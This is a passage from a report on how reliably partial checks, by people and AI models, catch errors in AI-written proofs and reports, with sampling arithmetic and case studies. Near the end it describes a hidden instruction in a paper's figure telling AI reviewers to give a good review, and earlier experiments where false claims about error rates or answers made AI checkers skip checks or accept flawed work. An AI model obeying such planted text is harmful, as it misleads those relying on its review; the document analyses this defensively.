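Supposedly neutral priors can give different results, so using one still involves a choice. Winkler and colleagues tried several priors meant to express no information about the risk of the contrast agent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the risk had a 95% chance of being below a limit that ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. The choice would have mattered much less with more data that included some reactions.

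They recommend using what people already know. For example, a doctor might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, the doctor could be 95% sure that the risk was below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Most of that confidence comes from experience with the old agent.

Sometimes background facts supply a prior directly. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, describe Haldane's example of a primrose with 12 pairs of chromosomes of similar size. Two genes chosen at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 of 12 cases, so Haldane assigned that a probability of 11/12 before looking at any seedlings. There is no comparable fact about AI-written proofs from which to calculate a prior.

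The nearest equivalent would be a set of similar outputs from the same system that experts had checked in full. By the rule of three, experts would have to check about 300 whole proofs and find no fatal step in any of them to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such proofs contain one. At 33 hours each, that is about 10,000 hours of work. The conclusion would apply only to proofs of the same kind, written by the same system.

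A small sample with no errors in it does little to rule out a single error elsewhere in the output. If 1% of proofs have one fatal step, finding no error in 40 sampled steps of the next proof lowers the probability that it has one from 1% to 0.9%, so a reader who is willing to accept the proof after the check should have been willing to accept it before.

A small sample is far more useful when the main danger is a general breakdown rather than a single error. Suppose a system usually writes accurate reports, but 5% of the time it loses access to its sources and invents a third of the claims. Ten random claims from a broken 300-claim report would all be true only about 1.6% of the time. If all ten are true, the probability of a breakdown falls from 5% to less than 0.1%. Ten checks would miss a single false claim in a report of that length 97% of the time.

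De Morgan similarly explained why a few cases can justify a general conclusion. If people already have good reason to think that a process follows uniform laws, they can learn as much from one new case as they would from many without that background. Checking a few pages can rule out a printing fault that affects every page, but a typing error on one page gives no information about the others. A subtle mistake in a proof is usually more like the typing error.

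Mathematicians also don't accept a high probability as proof. Wagenmakers and colleagues mention Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and few people expect an exception, but it remains unproved.

### A limit on every method of selection

Random inspection is only one way to choose which segments to check. A reader could take every tenth step, favour the longest steps, or follow a hunch. Whatever the method, each segment i has some probability q_i of being checked. These probabilities must add up to the expected number of checks:

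q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N = n

If a reader checks n of N segments, the segments' probabilities of being checked average n/N. They can't all be above average, so at least one segment has a probability of n/N or less. If the only error is in that segment, the reader finds it with probability at most n/N. When each segment is a step and the reader checks 40 of 400, no method can guarantee more than a 10% chance of finding the error wherever it is. Random inspection reaches this limit because it gives every step a 10% chance of being checked.

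Spreading the checks more evenly doesn't raise the limit. A reader who checks one random step from each block of ten will sample every part of the proof, but each step still has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked. A reader who checks the entire proof 10% of the time and none of it otherwise has the same 10% chance of finding a single error.

Using the results of earlier checks to decide what to check next doesn't help either, unless the correct steps contain clues to where the error is. Until the reader reaches the bad step, everything they check is correct, so they make the same choices as they would in a flawless proof. There, the probabilities of checking each step add up to the expected number of checks, as before.

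To do better than random inspection, a reader needs information about where the error is likely to be. Suppose an expert marks 20 of the 400 steps as difficult, and the reader checks all 20, along with 20 random steps from the other 380. If there is a 50% chance that the error is in a difficult step, the reader finds it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 20/380, or about 53%, compared with 10% for checking 40 random steps. This method is better as long as the difficult steps have more than a 5% chance of containing the error, since they make up 5% of the proof. If the error is in one of the other steps, the chance of finding it drops to 5.3%.

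The worst case matters most when someone wants an error to go unnoticed. Aslam and colleagues assume that a person who rigs an election will tamper with only as many precincts as needed to change the result. Someone who also knew which precincts officials were least likely to audit would choose those. If every precinct is equally likely to be audited, none is safer to tamper with than another.

A reader can combine expert judgment with random selection and still have a guarantee. Aslam and colleagues consider elections in which the losing candidate may choose some precincts to audit. Because those choices might be poor, they give them no credit and recommend drawing the full random sample from the remaining precincts. In the proof, the reader would check the 20 difficult steps first and then a random 361 of the other 380, or 95% of them. That makes 381 checks, only one more than random inspection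 alone needs for a 95% chance of catching the error.

### Checking everything or nothing

A reader who knows nothing about where the error is must still decide how many steps to check. Under certain assumptions, the most economical choice is to check either all of them or none. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming popularized this all-or-none rule in manufacturing through his book *Out of the Crisis*.

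SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule for a factory that buys parts. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. Skipping an inspection costs p × k2 on average, compared with k1 for doing it. Because this comparison is the same for every part, the factory should inspect none of them if p is below k1/k2 and all of them if p is above it.

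In one of Deming's examples, a company made televisions with circuits that cost $0.30 each to test. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested every one, which wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, so the store should have checked them all.

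The same reasoning applies to a proof with a probability π of containing one fatal step, equally likely to be anywhere. Suppose each check costs c and an undetected fatal step causes a loss of L. The expected total cost of checking n steps is:

c × n + πL × (1 − n/N)

Each extra check adds c and removes πL/N of expected loss. Neither amount depends on how many steps the reader has already checked, so if one check is worthwhile, all of them are.

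The table uses a 50% chance of a fatal step and five minutes per check. It measures losses in hours of expert time, such as the time colleagues would waste building on a false theorem.

| Steps checked | Expected total cost if a missed error wastes 200 hours | Expected total cost if it wastes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| 40 | 93 hours | 21 hours |
| 200 | 67 hours | 27 hours |
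| 400 | 33 hours | 33 hours |

The reader should check every step if a missed error would waste more than 67 hours (200, for example), and no steps if it would waste less (40, for example). At 67 hours, all the options take the same amount of time on average. Checking a tenth of the proof never takes the least time on average, except as a tie at that point.

A reader who stops after finding the fatal step has even less reason to stop early when every step checked so far is correct. The first step checked has a 1 in 800 chance of being the fatal one. Each correct step leaves fewer places for the error to be, so each check is more valuable than the one before. If the first 399 steps checked are correct, the 400th has a 1 in 401 chance of being fatal. Stopping at the error also saves time, which lowers the break-even loss from 67 hours to about 50.

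The rule also holds for more complicated processes. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* covers a batch of items that goes through several stages of production, where any number of items can be inspected at each stage. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at every stage. The rule also keeps the same form if the checker sometimes overlooks errors. If the checker recognises a bad step with probability s, each check reduces the expected loss by s × πL/N, which is less than with a perfect checker but still the same for every step.

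The rule can fail for several reasons, including a larger number of errors. Suppose the 300-claim report has a 50% chance of containing three false claims, and a reader who finds one will reject the report. Later checks are worth less than earlier ones because the reader may already have found an error. If each check takes five minutes and accepting a bad report wastes 40 hours, the expected total of checking time and wasted time is 20 hours with no checks and 25 hours with a full check. The total is lowest, at about 14 hours, when the reader plans to check about 106 claims, or 35% of the report.

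Partial checking can also be best when some steps are more likely to be wrong or quicker to check than others. The reader should then weigh the effort of checking each step against the benefit, and may decide to check only the difficult ones. The same applies when finding one error gives clues about others, as it does when errors cluster.

Sometimes a full check would be worthwhile, but the reader doesn't have 33 hours. If a missed error would waste 200 hours, forty checks are still better than none, because they reduce the expected time lost from 100 hours to 93, including the time spent checking. They don't make the proof safe to rely on, because 90 of those hours are the expected loss from a missed error.

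Deming's rule also requires a stable process, with a defect rate that varies only by chance. SPC for Excel warns that even a factory following the "no inspection" rule must keep inspecting enough parts to know that its supplier's process is stable. The equivalent for AI outputs is to keep checking small samples for signs that the error rate has changed, as it could when a developer updates the model or users give it a new kind of problem.

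## Experiments on whether checkers recognise errors

The calculations so far assume that a checker who examines a bad segment always recognises it. Real checkers sometimes read a wrong step and accept it. If the output has one bad segment, the sample must include it, which has probability n/N, and the checker must then recognise the error, which has probability s, the checker's sensitivity. Therefore:

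detection probability = s × n/N

A checker with a sensitivity of 70% who examines 40 random steps of the 400-step proof has a 7% chance of finding the faulty one. Reading all 400 steps raises the chance only to 70%, the same chance a perfect checker would have after reading 280 random steps. A single reading can reach 95% only if the checker's sensitivity is at least 95%.

When an output has D bad segments and the checker recognises each one independently, the earlier shortcut becomes 1 − (1 − sf)^D. In the 300-claim report with three false claims, a checker with 70% sensitivity who inspects 30 claims has a 19.6% chance of finding at least one false claim, compared with 27.2% for a perfect checker.

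A clean result is also weaker evidence, because sf replaces f in the formula for the probability that a fatal step remains. If a proof has a 50% chance of containing one fatal step, and a checker with 70% sensitivity reads all of it and finds nothing, there is still a 23% chance that the proof contains one.

### Reading more than once

A reader with time for 400 checks could read the whole proof once or a random half of it twice. If the reader has an independent chance s of recognising the error each time they check the faulty step, reading half the proof twice finds it with probability ½ × (1 − (1 − s)²), or s − s²/2, which is less than the probability s from reading the whole proof once. A second check of a step adds only s(1 − s)/N to the detection probability, compared with s/N for the first, because it helps only if the reader missed the error the first time.

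The table compares three ways to allocate 400 checks at a sensitivity of 70%. In the last column, if one check misses an error, every repeat check misses it too.

| Use of 400 checks | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof once | 70% | 70% |
| Two random halves, chosen separately | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| One random half, twice | 45.5% | 35% |

After one complete reading, further readings help only to the extent that misses are independent. If each reading recognises the error with probability s and misses are fully independent, r readings find it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^r, so three readings at 70% find the error 97.3% of the time. If misses are fully shared, the probability stays at 70%. A realistic case lies between the two. For example, if a checker can never see 20% of errors and recognises the others 87.5% of the time, one reading finds 70% of errors and three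 find 79.8%, but no number of readings will find more than 80%.

Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that repeated checks by the same AI model mostly miss the same errors. They had their trained verifier judge each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable. On 94 proofs held back from training, a single verdict accepted 23% of the invalid proofs, and the eight together accepted 15%. If the misses had been independent, the eight together would have accepted fewer than 1 in 100,000.

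The verifier's false alarms also tended to recur on the same proofs. A single verdict accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs. If the mistakes had been independent, only 19% would have passed all eight verdicts, but 79.4% did. The extra readings therefore rejected few additional valid proofs, but they also corrected few of the verifier's mistakes.

### How often AI checkers find errors

One way to measure a checker's sensitivity is to plant errors in outputs and count how many it finds. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used two AI models to rewrite passages in machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they had 713 papers with one planted error each. Five AI models then read the papers and listed the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5, included the planted error among its first three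 passages for 19.2% of papers and among its first ten for 39.1%.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. SPOT, a test set by Son and colleagues (2025), uses natural errors. According to Xi and colleagues, human annotators identified its 91 errors in 83 papers, drawing on withdrawn papers and on comments from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. Collecting natural errors takes much more effort than planting them, and a withdrawn paper may contain other errors that nobody has recorded.

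The 888 proofs that experts graded for Kong and colleagues also contain natural errors, which AI models made while trying to prove university-level theorems. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38%. These figures include rejections made for mistaken reasons. Counting only rejections whose reasons and error location agreed with the experts' grading lowered the figures to 55% and 35%, and no model exceeded 56%. Judging these proofs is harder than everyday checking because the researchers removed the ones that were easy to judge.

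Most AI models have difficulty finding exactly where a solution goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to check 237 AI-written solutions to difficult physics questions. Each solution was set out in numbered steps, and 107 contained a false step. Physicists and two AI models had labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled their disagreements. On average, the checkers flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but named the first false step in only 26%.

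Closer reading may help checkers recognise errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared several ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models to check 21 AI-written proofs, ten of which were invalid. In the most demanding method, the model had to expand every step into a detailed derivation, list what the step relied on from the rest of the proof, and prove or precisely cite any outside result. A proof was accepted only if every step passed. If the model found a flaw, it had to re-examine it before rejecting the proof.

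Over three trials, this method identified all ten invalid proofs. Asking the model to judge the whole proof at once identified an average of 7.7, and checking sentence by sentence without the extra requirements identified nine. All the simpler methods repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof, which is another sign that different checks miss the same errors. Changing how the model read that proof exposed the error, while repeating the same reading did not.

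Ten proofs are too few to establish high sensitivity, because a method that misses none of ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The proofs were also public. Sun found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, and suspected that it had been trained on material about them.

The table puts sensitivity beside the rate at which each checker wrongly rejected correct outputs.

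| Checker | Material | Flawed outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (Kong and colleagues) | University-level proofs | 73% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Kong and colleagues) | University-level proofs | 49% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Kong and colleagues) | University-level proofs | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once (Sun) | Research-level proofs | 77% | 24% |
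| GPT-5.4 models, detailed step checking (Sun) | Research-level proofs | 100% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Yeadon and colleagues) | Physics solutions | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Yeadon and colleagues) | Physics solutions | 73% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Yeadon and colleagues) | Physics solutions | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest sensitivity of the physics checkers but is almost useless because it flags nearly everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 77% of flawed outputs in one study and 49% in the other. The studies used different material, and Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement as an error, while Kong and colleagues counted only fatal ones. Sensitivity measured on one kind of output is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity on another kind.

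None of these figures comes from an output of several hundred steps. In the physics study, the solutions with wrong answers had a median of 12.5 steps. Errors may be harder to locate in longer solutions, as an experiment by Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) suggests. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports how often older models identified the first wrong step in flawed solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o found it in 54% of school-level solutions, which averaged about six steps, and in 39% of solutions to harder problems, which averaged about 13. A random guess would have been right 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. Length may explain only part of the drop, because the longer solutions were also to harder problems.

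### How often human experts find errors

Evidence about human checkers is less precise. Xi and colleagues cite Shah's 2022 survey of peer review, which covers controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers.

Disagreements between experts give a minimum for how often they are wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently checked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the annotators were wrong at least 7% of the time on average. They agreed on the exact step 43% of the time, so at least 28% of the error locations they gave were wrong. The true figures could be higher, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

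The main study compared physicists with a pair of AI models that debated each solution. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of cases. When both named a step, they chose the same one about half the time. Some of these disagreements arise because it is hard to decide which of two adjacent steps first goes wrong, but human labels are still an imperfect standard for measuring AI checkers.

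Sensitivity may also be lower when errors are rare. Nearly half of the outputs in these experiments were flawed, so checkers had good reason to expect errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images often miss items that rarely appear. If the same is true of reading proofs, someone looking for one bad step in 400 will do worse than the experiments suggest.

Relying on AI tools could also weaken human checkers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients or other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall.

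### An experiment with limited lookups

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how many errors a partial check catches. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, reviewed short financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in total. Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one, such as a figure from an earlier period or another company, or the right number with two digits swapped.

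The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. Lijo allowed the reviewer 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups and tested 25 defective drafts at each limit. A draft counted as a success only if the reviewer replaced the wrong figure with the correct one.

| Lookups allowed | Drafts corrected | Expected from random lookups |
|---|---|---|
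| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | 48% | At most 45% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

Lijo calculated the 15% figure. It is higher than 1 in 9, presumably because more than one line could expose some of the errors. Each of three random lookups would have a 15% chance of exposing an error, so together they would have at most a 45% chance.

With one lookup, the reviewer corrected eight of 25 drafts, about twice as many as expected from random choice. This was probably not luck, since random choice would do that well only about 3% of the time. With three lookups, the reviewer did little better than random choice. The reviewer seems to have checked the most suspicious figure first and then had few clues to guide the other two lookups.

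When the wrong figure came from another company, the same number appeared twice in the draft, which left a visible clue. The reviewer corrected 89% of these errors across the tests with at least one lookup, compared with 44% to 67% for the other kinds of error. This fits the earlier point that a reviewer can beat random inspection only with information about where the error is. A subtle mistake in a proof may leave no clue as obvious as a repeated number.

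In the next part of the experiment, the reviewer decided how much to check. Its instructions gave the time a lookup took (three minutes), the time a missed error would waste (ten hours), and an error rate for the drafts. In 96% of the reviews where the stated rate was true, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine, which is close to the all-or-none rule.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts and told it that 3% contained an error, when the true rate was 30% (12 drafts). The reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 drafts and left nine of the 12 wrong figures uncorrected. When it knew the true rate, it corrected all 12. In a third version, Lijo repeated the false 3% rate but told the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. The reviewer still left seven wrong figures uncorrected.

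These failures happened because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that exposed the wrong figure. Across the three versions, it looked up such a line 20 times and corrected the figure every time. In the formula, s was close to 1, and the false error rate reduced n. The experiment was small and used one model on a simple task, but it shows why a measured sensitivity isn't enough to predict what a reviewer will catch.

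False information can also reduce s itself. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI checkers 82 flawed physics solutions with wrong final answers and told them that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers received the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they received no answer. In 177 cases, the checkers named the exact first error when given no answer. They accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when told that its wrong answer was correct.

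Knowing the true answer helped checkers mainly when the solution's own answer was wrong, which they could see by comparing the two. It gave no clear benefit on the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, where the share flagged changed by −8 percentage points (95% interval −20 to +3). These results therefore give no reason to expect that knowing a theorem is true helps a checker find a gap in its proof.

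### False alarms

A checker who sometimes rejects correct steps is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer output. If the checker wrongly rejects each correct step with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n correct steps is 1 − (1 − a)^n. At a rate of 1%, the checker would raise at least one false alarm in a completely correct 400-step proof 98% of the time, and four on average. For a 40-step sample from that proof, the chance of at least one is 33%. To keep the chance below 5% for the whole proof, the checker could wrongly reject no more than about 1 in 7,800 correct steps.

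Yeadon and colleagues measured false alarms when AI checkers judged the physics solutions one step at a time, seeing the earlier steps but not the later ones. Claude Fable 5 raised no alarm in 96.7% of the correct solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash raised none in 17.8%. If correct solutions had about ten steps and false alarms were independent, the false-alarm rates would be about 0.3% and 16% per step. At those rates, a rule that rejects a proof after any alarm would reject 74% of correct 400-step proofs checked by Fable 5 and almost all of those checked by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which would average about 63 false alarms per proof.

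Someone has to examine the alarms before acting on them. Suppose a checker with 70% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate reads the whole proof, which contains one bad step. On average it raises 0.7 genuine alarms and four false ones, so about one alarm in seven is genuine. An expert who spends 16 minutes on each alarm would need about 75 minutes, compared with more than 100 hours to read the proof. But if the expert confirms only 70% of genuine errors, the two stages together find the bad step 49% of the time.

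Checkers can usually trade missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how readily they flag something as an error. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a standard model of detection, in which people whose skills have declined must work without their usual AI tool. These people recognise 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% at a false-alarm rate of 20%, with no improvement in skill. Gan and Gan calculated these figures from assumed values, but the example shows why the share of errors recognised means little without the matching false-alarm rate.

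Many false alarms on proofs come from excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues, 94 of them for faults such as conventional omissions or harmless notation. In one of Sun's cases, the step-by-step method flagged the assumption that a certain kind of group was linear, although specialists take this for granted. A reader from outside the field might find such an alarm useful, but it does not show that the proof is wrong.

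### Partial ratings

Partial checks work much better for scoring an output, as in *LongEval*. Krishna and colleagues compared scores based on half of the units with full scores and found a Kendall's tau of up to 0.89. Ignoring ties, that means about 94% of pairs of summaries were in the same order under both scores.

Three annotators rated each summary, and each checked a different random half of its units. Three separate random halves together cover about 88% of a text. In early tests, this worked better than giving every annotator the same units, which fits the comparison above between reading different parts and rereading the same part.

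Judging small units also made the ratings more consistent. When annotators gave whole summaries of science fiction stories a single score out of 100, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they judged clause-sized units and the researchers averaged the results, the average standard deviation fell to 6.8 points. This is a good reason to divide a text into segments, even if the reader intends to check all of them.

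A score can be accurate even when the check has missed the only error. Suppose a 300-claim report contains one false claim, so its true score is 99.67%. A reader who checks 150 random claims has an even chance of including the false one, and will calculate a score of 99.33% if it is included and 100% if it is not. Both scores are within 0.34 points of the true score, but a reader who calculates 100% has not found the false claim. Half the time, the reader will give this report the same score as a report with no false claims.

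When summaries differ greatly in quality, a few misses of this kind hardly affect the correlation between partial and full scores.

### Errors with no single location

Random inspection can select only segments that exist. Suppose a theorem is about all real numbers, but its proof covers only positive and negative numbers and omits zero. Every step in the proof may still be correct. The same problem arises if a theorem states that two conditions are equivalent, but the proof shows only that the first implies the second. For a checker who judges each step in isolation, D is zero, so even checking all 400 steps would not find the error.

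A reader can notice such a gap at the step that concludes the proof, but only if they know what the other steps have established. Someone who reads a random sample of 40 steps that includes this one has not read enough to know whether the proof covers every case.

Some errors lie in the relation between two steps. For example, step 30 may assume that a quantity is positive, and step 290 may set it to zero. Each step looks reasonable alone, so the reader has to see both to recognise the error. A random sample of 40 steps from a 400-step output has just under a 1% chance of including both (40/400 × 39/399), compared with a 10% chance of including a single faulty step. The reader would need to check 390 steps for a 95% chance of including both.

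Dividing the work between people has the same weakness. Ten perfect checkers who each read a different 40 steps are certain to find an error that lies within one step. But if the error is a conflict between two steps, and they divide the steps at random, the chance that the same person receives both is only 9.8%. They could improve on this by sharing a list of assumptions and definitions, so that each person can compare a step with what the others have read.

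Checkers can miss errors even when they see the whole proof. In the study by Kong and colleagues, two models checked complete proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of which had structural errors, which the researchers define as incomplete arguments or incorrect references to earlier steps. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 59 proofs with such errors. The researchers suggest that current AI checkers struggle with errors that require examining the argument as a whole.

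Some measurements of sensitivity exclude omissions. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to count an omitted proof as an error unless the text also stated something false, so their results give little information about how often a checker would notice a missing case.

A reader can look for such gaps separately by comparing the theorem with the proof's stated conclusion and checking that the list of cases is complete. The same applies to research reports. All 300 claims in a report on a drug may be true, but its recommendation may still be dangerous because the report omits a trial that found serious side effects.

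## Decisive errors found in AI-written proofs and reports

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an AI model it had not made public. A day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

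OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results, in subjects from geometry to computer science. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and acknowledged that some might contain errors.

### A random tenth of the 722 manuscripts

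If a mathematics department had read a random 72 of the manuscripts, a tenth of the collection, it would have had a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three withdrawn manuscripts. This is about the same as the chance for the three false claims in the 300-claim report. The table gives the results for other ways of counting the flawed manuscripts.

| What the sample has to include | Chance with 72 manuscripts | Manuscripts needed for 95% |
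|---|---|---|
| The manuscript whose argument failed | 10% | 686 |
| At least one of the three withdrawn | 27% | 456 |
| At least one of the 17 withdrawn or revised | 84% | 116 |

The 27% figure is based on counting the three withdrawn manuscripts as separate chances to find the error, but all three were withdrawn for the same reason. Someone reading a dependent manuscript might accept the construction because another manuscript appeared to justify it. If every reader did that, the error could be found only in the manuscript whose argument failed, and the chance of finding it would be 10%. Readers who traced the construction back to its source would have a better chance.

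A reviewer may also miss the error in a sampled manuscript. At the 70% sensitivity used earlier, the 27% falls to about 20%. If the department also checked only a random tenth of the steps in each sampled manuscript, its chance of even reading the step with the wrong sign would be about 1%.

Some of the manuscripts would have been hard to judge, and a reader who can't follow an argument is unlikely to notice a wrong sign in it. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the writing AI rubbish. It also reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

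The 84% in the last row is encouraging only if any correction counts, however minor. Retraction Watch lists repaired proofs and corrected statements among the 14 revisions, but also clearer hypotheses and an update to an obsolete citation. A department that drew one of these manuscripts might have found only the obsolete citation.

Even if a check of the 72 manuscripts had found no flaws, the 95% upper confidence limit on the number of flawed manuscripts would have been 27, more than the 17 that OpenAI changed.

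### How the sign error came to light

News outlets disagree about who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits researchers with finding errors in some of the papers and OpenAI with finding the sign error.

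OpenAI's statement is the closest of these to a first-hand account, but the company benefits from being seen to catch its own mistakes. Both versions could be true if an outside reader reported the error and OpenAI then traced it to the dependent manuscripts.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of the manuscripts related to number theory, and Infobae reports that only seven of them seemed relevant to him. Neither account describes a random sample, because mathematicians mostly read work in their own field. A random sample of 30 would have had a 4% chance of including the manuscript whose argument failed. A specialist in the right field is far more likely to pick up that manuscript and recognise the mistake, but a manuscript in a field with few specialists may never get a careful reader.

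Readers could also have used OpenAI's disclosure that about 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer had checked in the Lean language. If the same share of manuscripts had such proofs, drawing 72 at random from the other 58% would have raised each one's chance of selection from 10% to about 17%.

The three withdrawals are a minimum count of the flawed manuscripts, because others may contain errors that nobody has found. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would emerge. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

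At the end of November 2026, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. Citing The Conversation, it added that other manuscripts had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. If so, more than three manuscripts had decisive errors, though not all of the original 14 revisions were that serious.

Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a rate of 0.4%, but the model's error rate across everything it wrote could be much higher. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

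### First Proof problem 2

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems for testing whether AI systems can write proofs that experts can check. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts on 14 February 2026. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought that at least five of the other attempts had a high chance of being correct.

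OpenAI's staff had passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems they had chosen the best of several attempts. The company doesn't list which problems were handled this way, so we can't tell from this case how well any particular check worked. OpenAI described the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation, and Scientific American reported that the First Proof team was planning a second round with tighter controls.

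OpenAI also doesn't say where the attempt went wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a single faulty step that a random sample could have included.

A reader with time to check only two of the ten attempts, chosen at random, would have had a 20% chance of checking problem 2. Using OpenAI's confidence as a guide would probably have lowered that chance, because the reader would naturally check the doubtful attempts first.

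The problem authors had already found their own solutions, so they could compare the model's argument with one they understood. Most readers of AI-written proofs don't have this advantage, and nobody has it when an AI system is the first to solve a problem.

### An audit of ten earlier results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced ten results on long-standing open problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, each covering one chapter of the manuscript. It reports no confirmed mathematical error in any of the main results, and that one allegation of an error turned out to be mistaken.

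This clean result came from a partial check, and the amount of checking varied widely. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. One reviewer of chapter 1 recalculated its central constant and got the same value, about 0.604, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Neither assessment of chapter 8 found a confirmed error, but one recommended major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as incompletely verified, which they distinguish from both a confirmed error and a successful check.

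The reviewers chose what to examine, so there is no sampling fraction to put into the formula. An error in an estimate that nobody re-derived had no chance of being found, whereas random inspection would have given it a small but known chance. Choosing also let the reviewers concentrate on constants, signs and the conditions of borrowed theorems, where one mistake can do a lot of damage.

Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and contributed to the assessments, so they are not independent of the record they summarise. They also caution that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers.

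The mistaken allegation concerned chapter 6, which is about quantum information. An early audit reported that a condition in one of the lemmas was reversed. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over a symbol shows that the formula refers to the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to refer to the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original.

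More checkers would not have helped if they all worked from the same extracted text, because they would all have seen the same wrong formula. Faulty extraction could also hide a real error, for example by deleting a minus sign that should not have been in the original.

An AI checker sometimes processes text that a human reader does not see. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found it because he was searching for such hidden instructions. An AI checker that followed the instruction would be less likely to report any error in the paper, however many times it read the paper.

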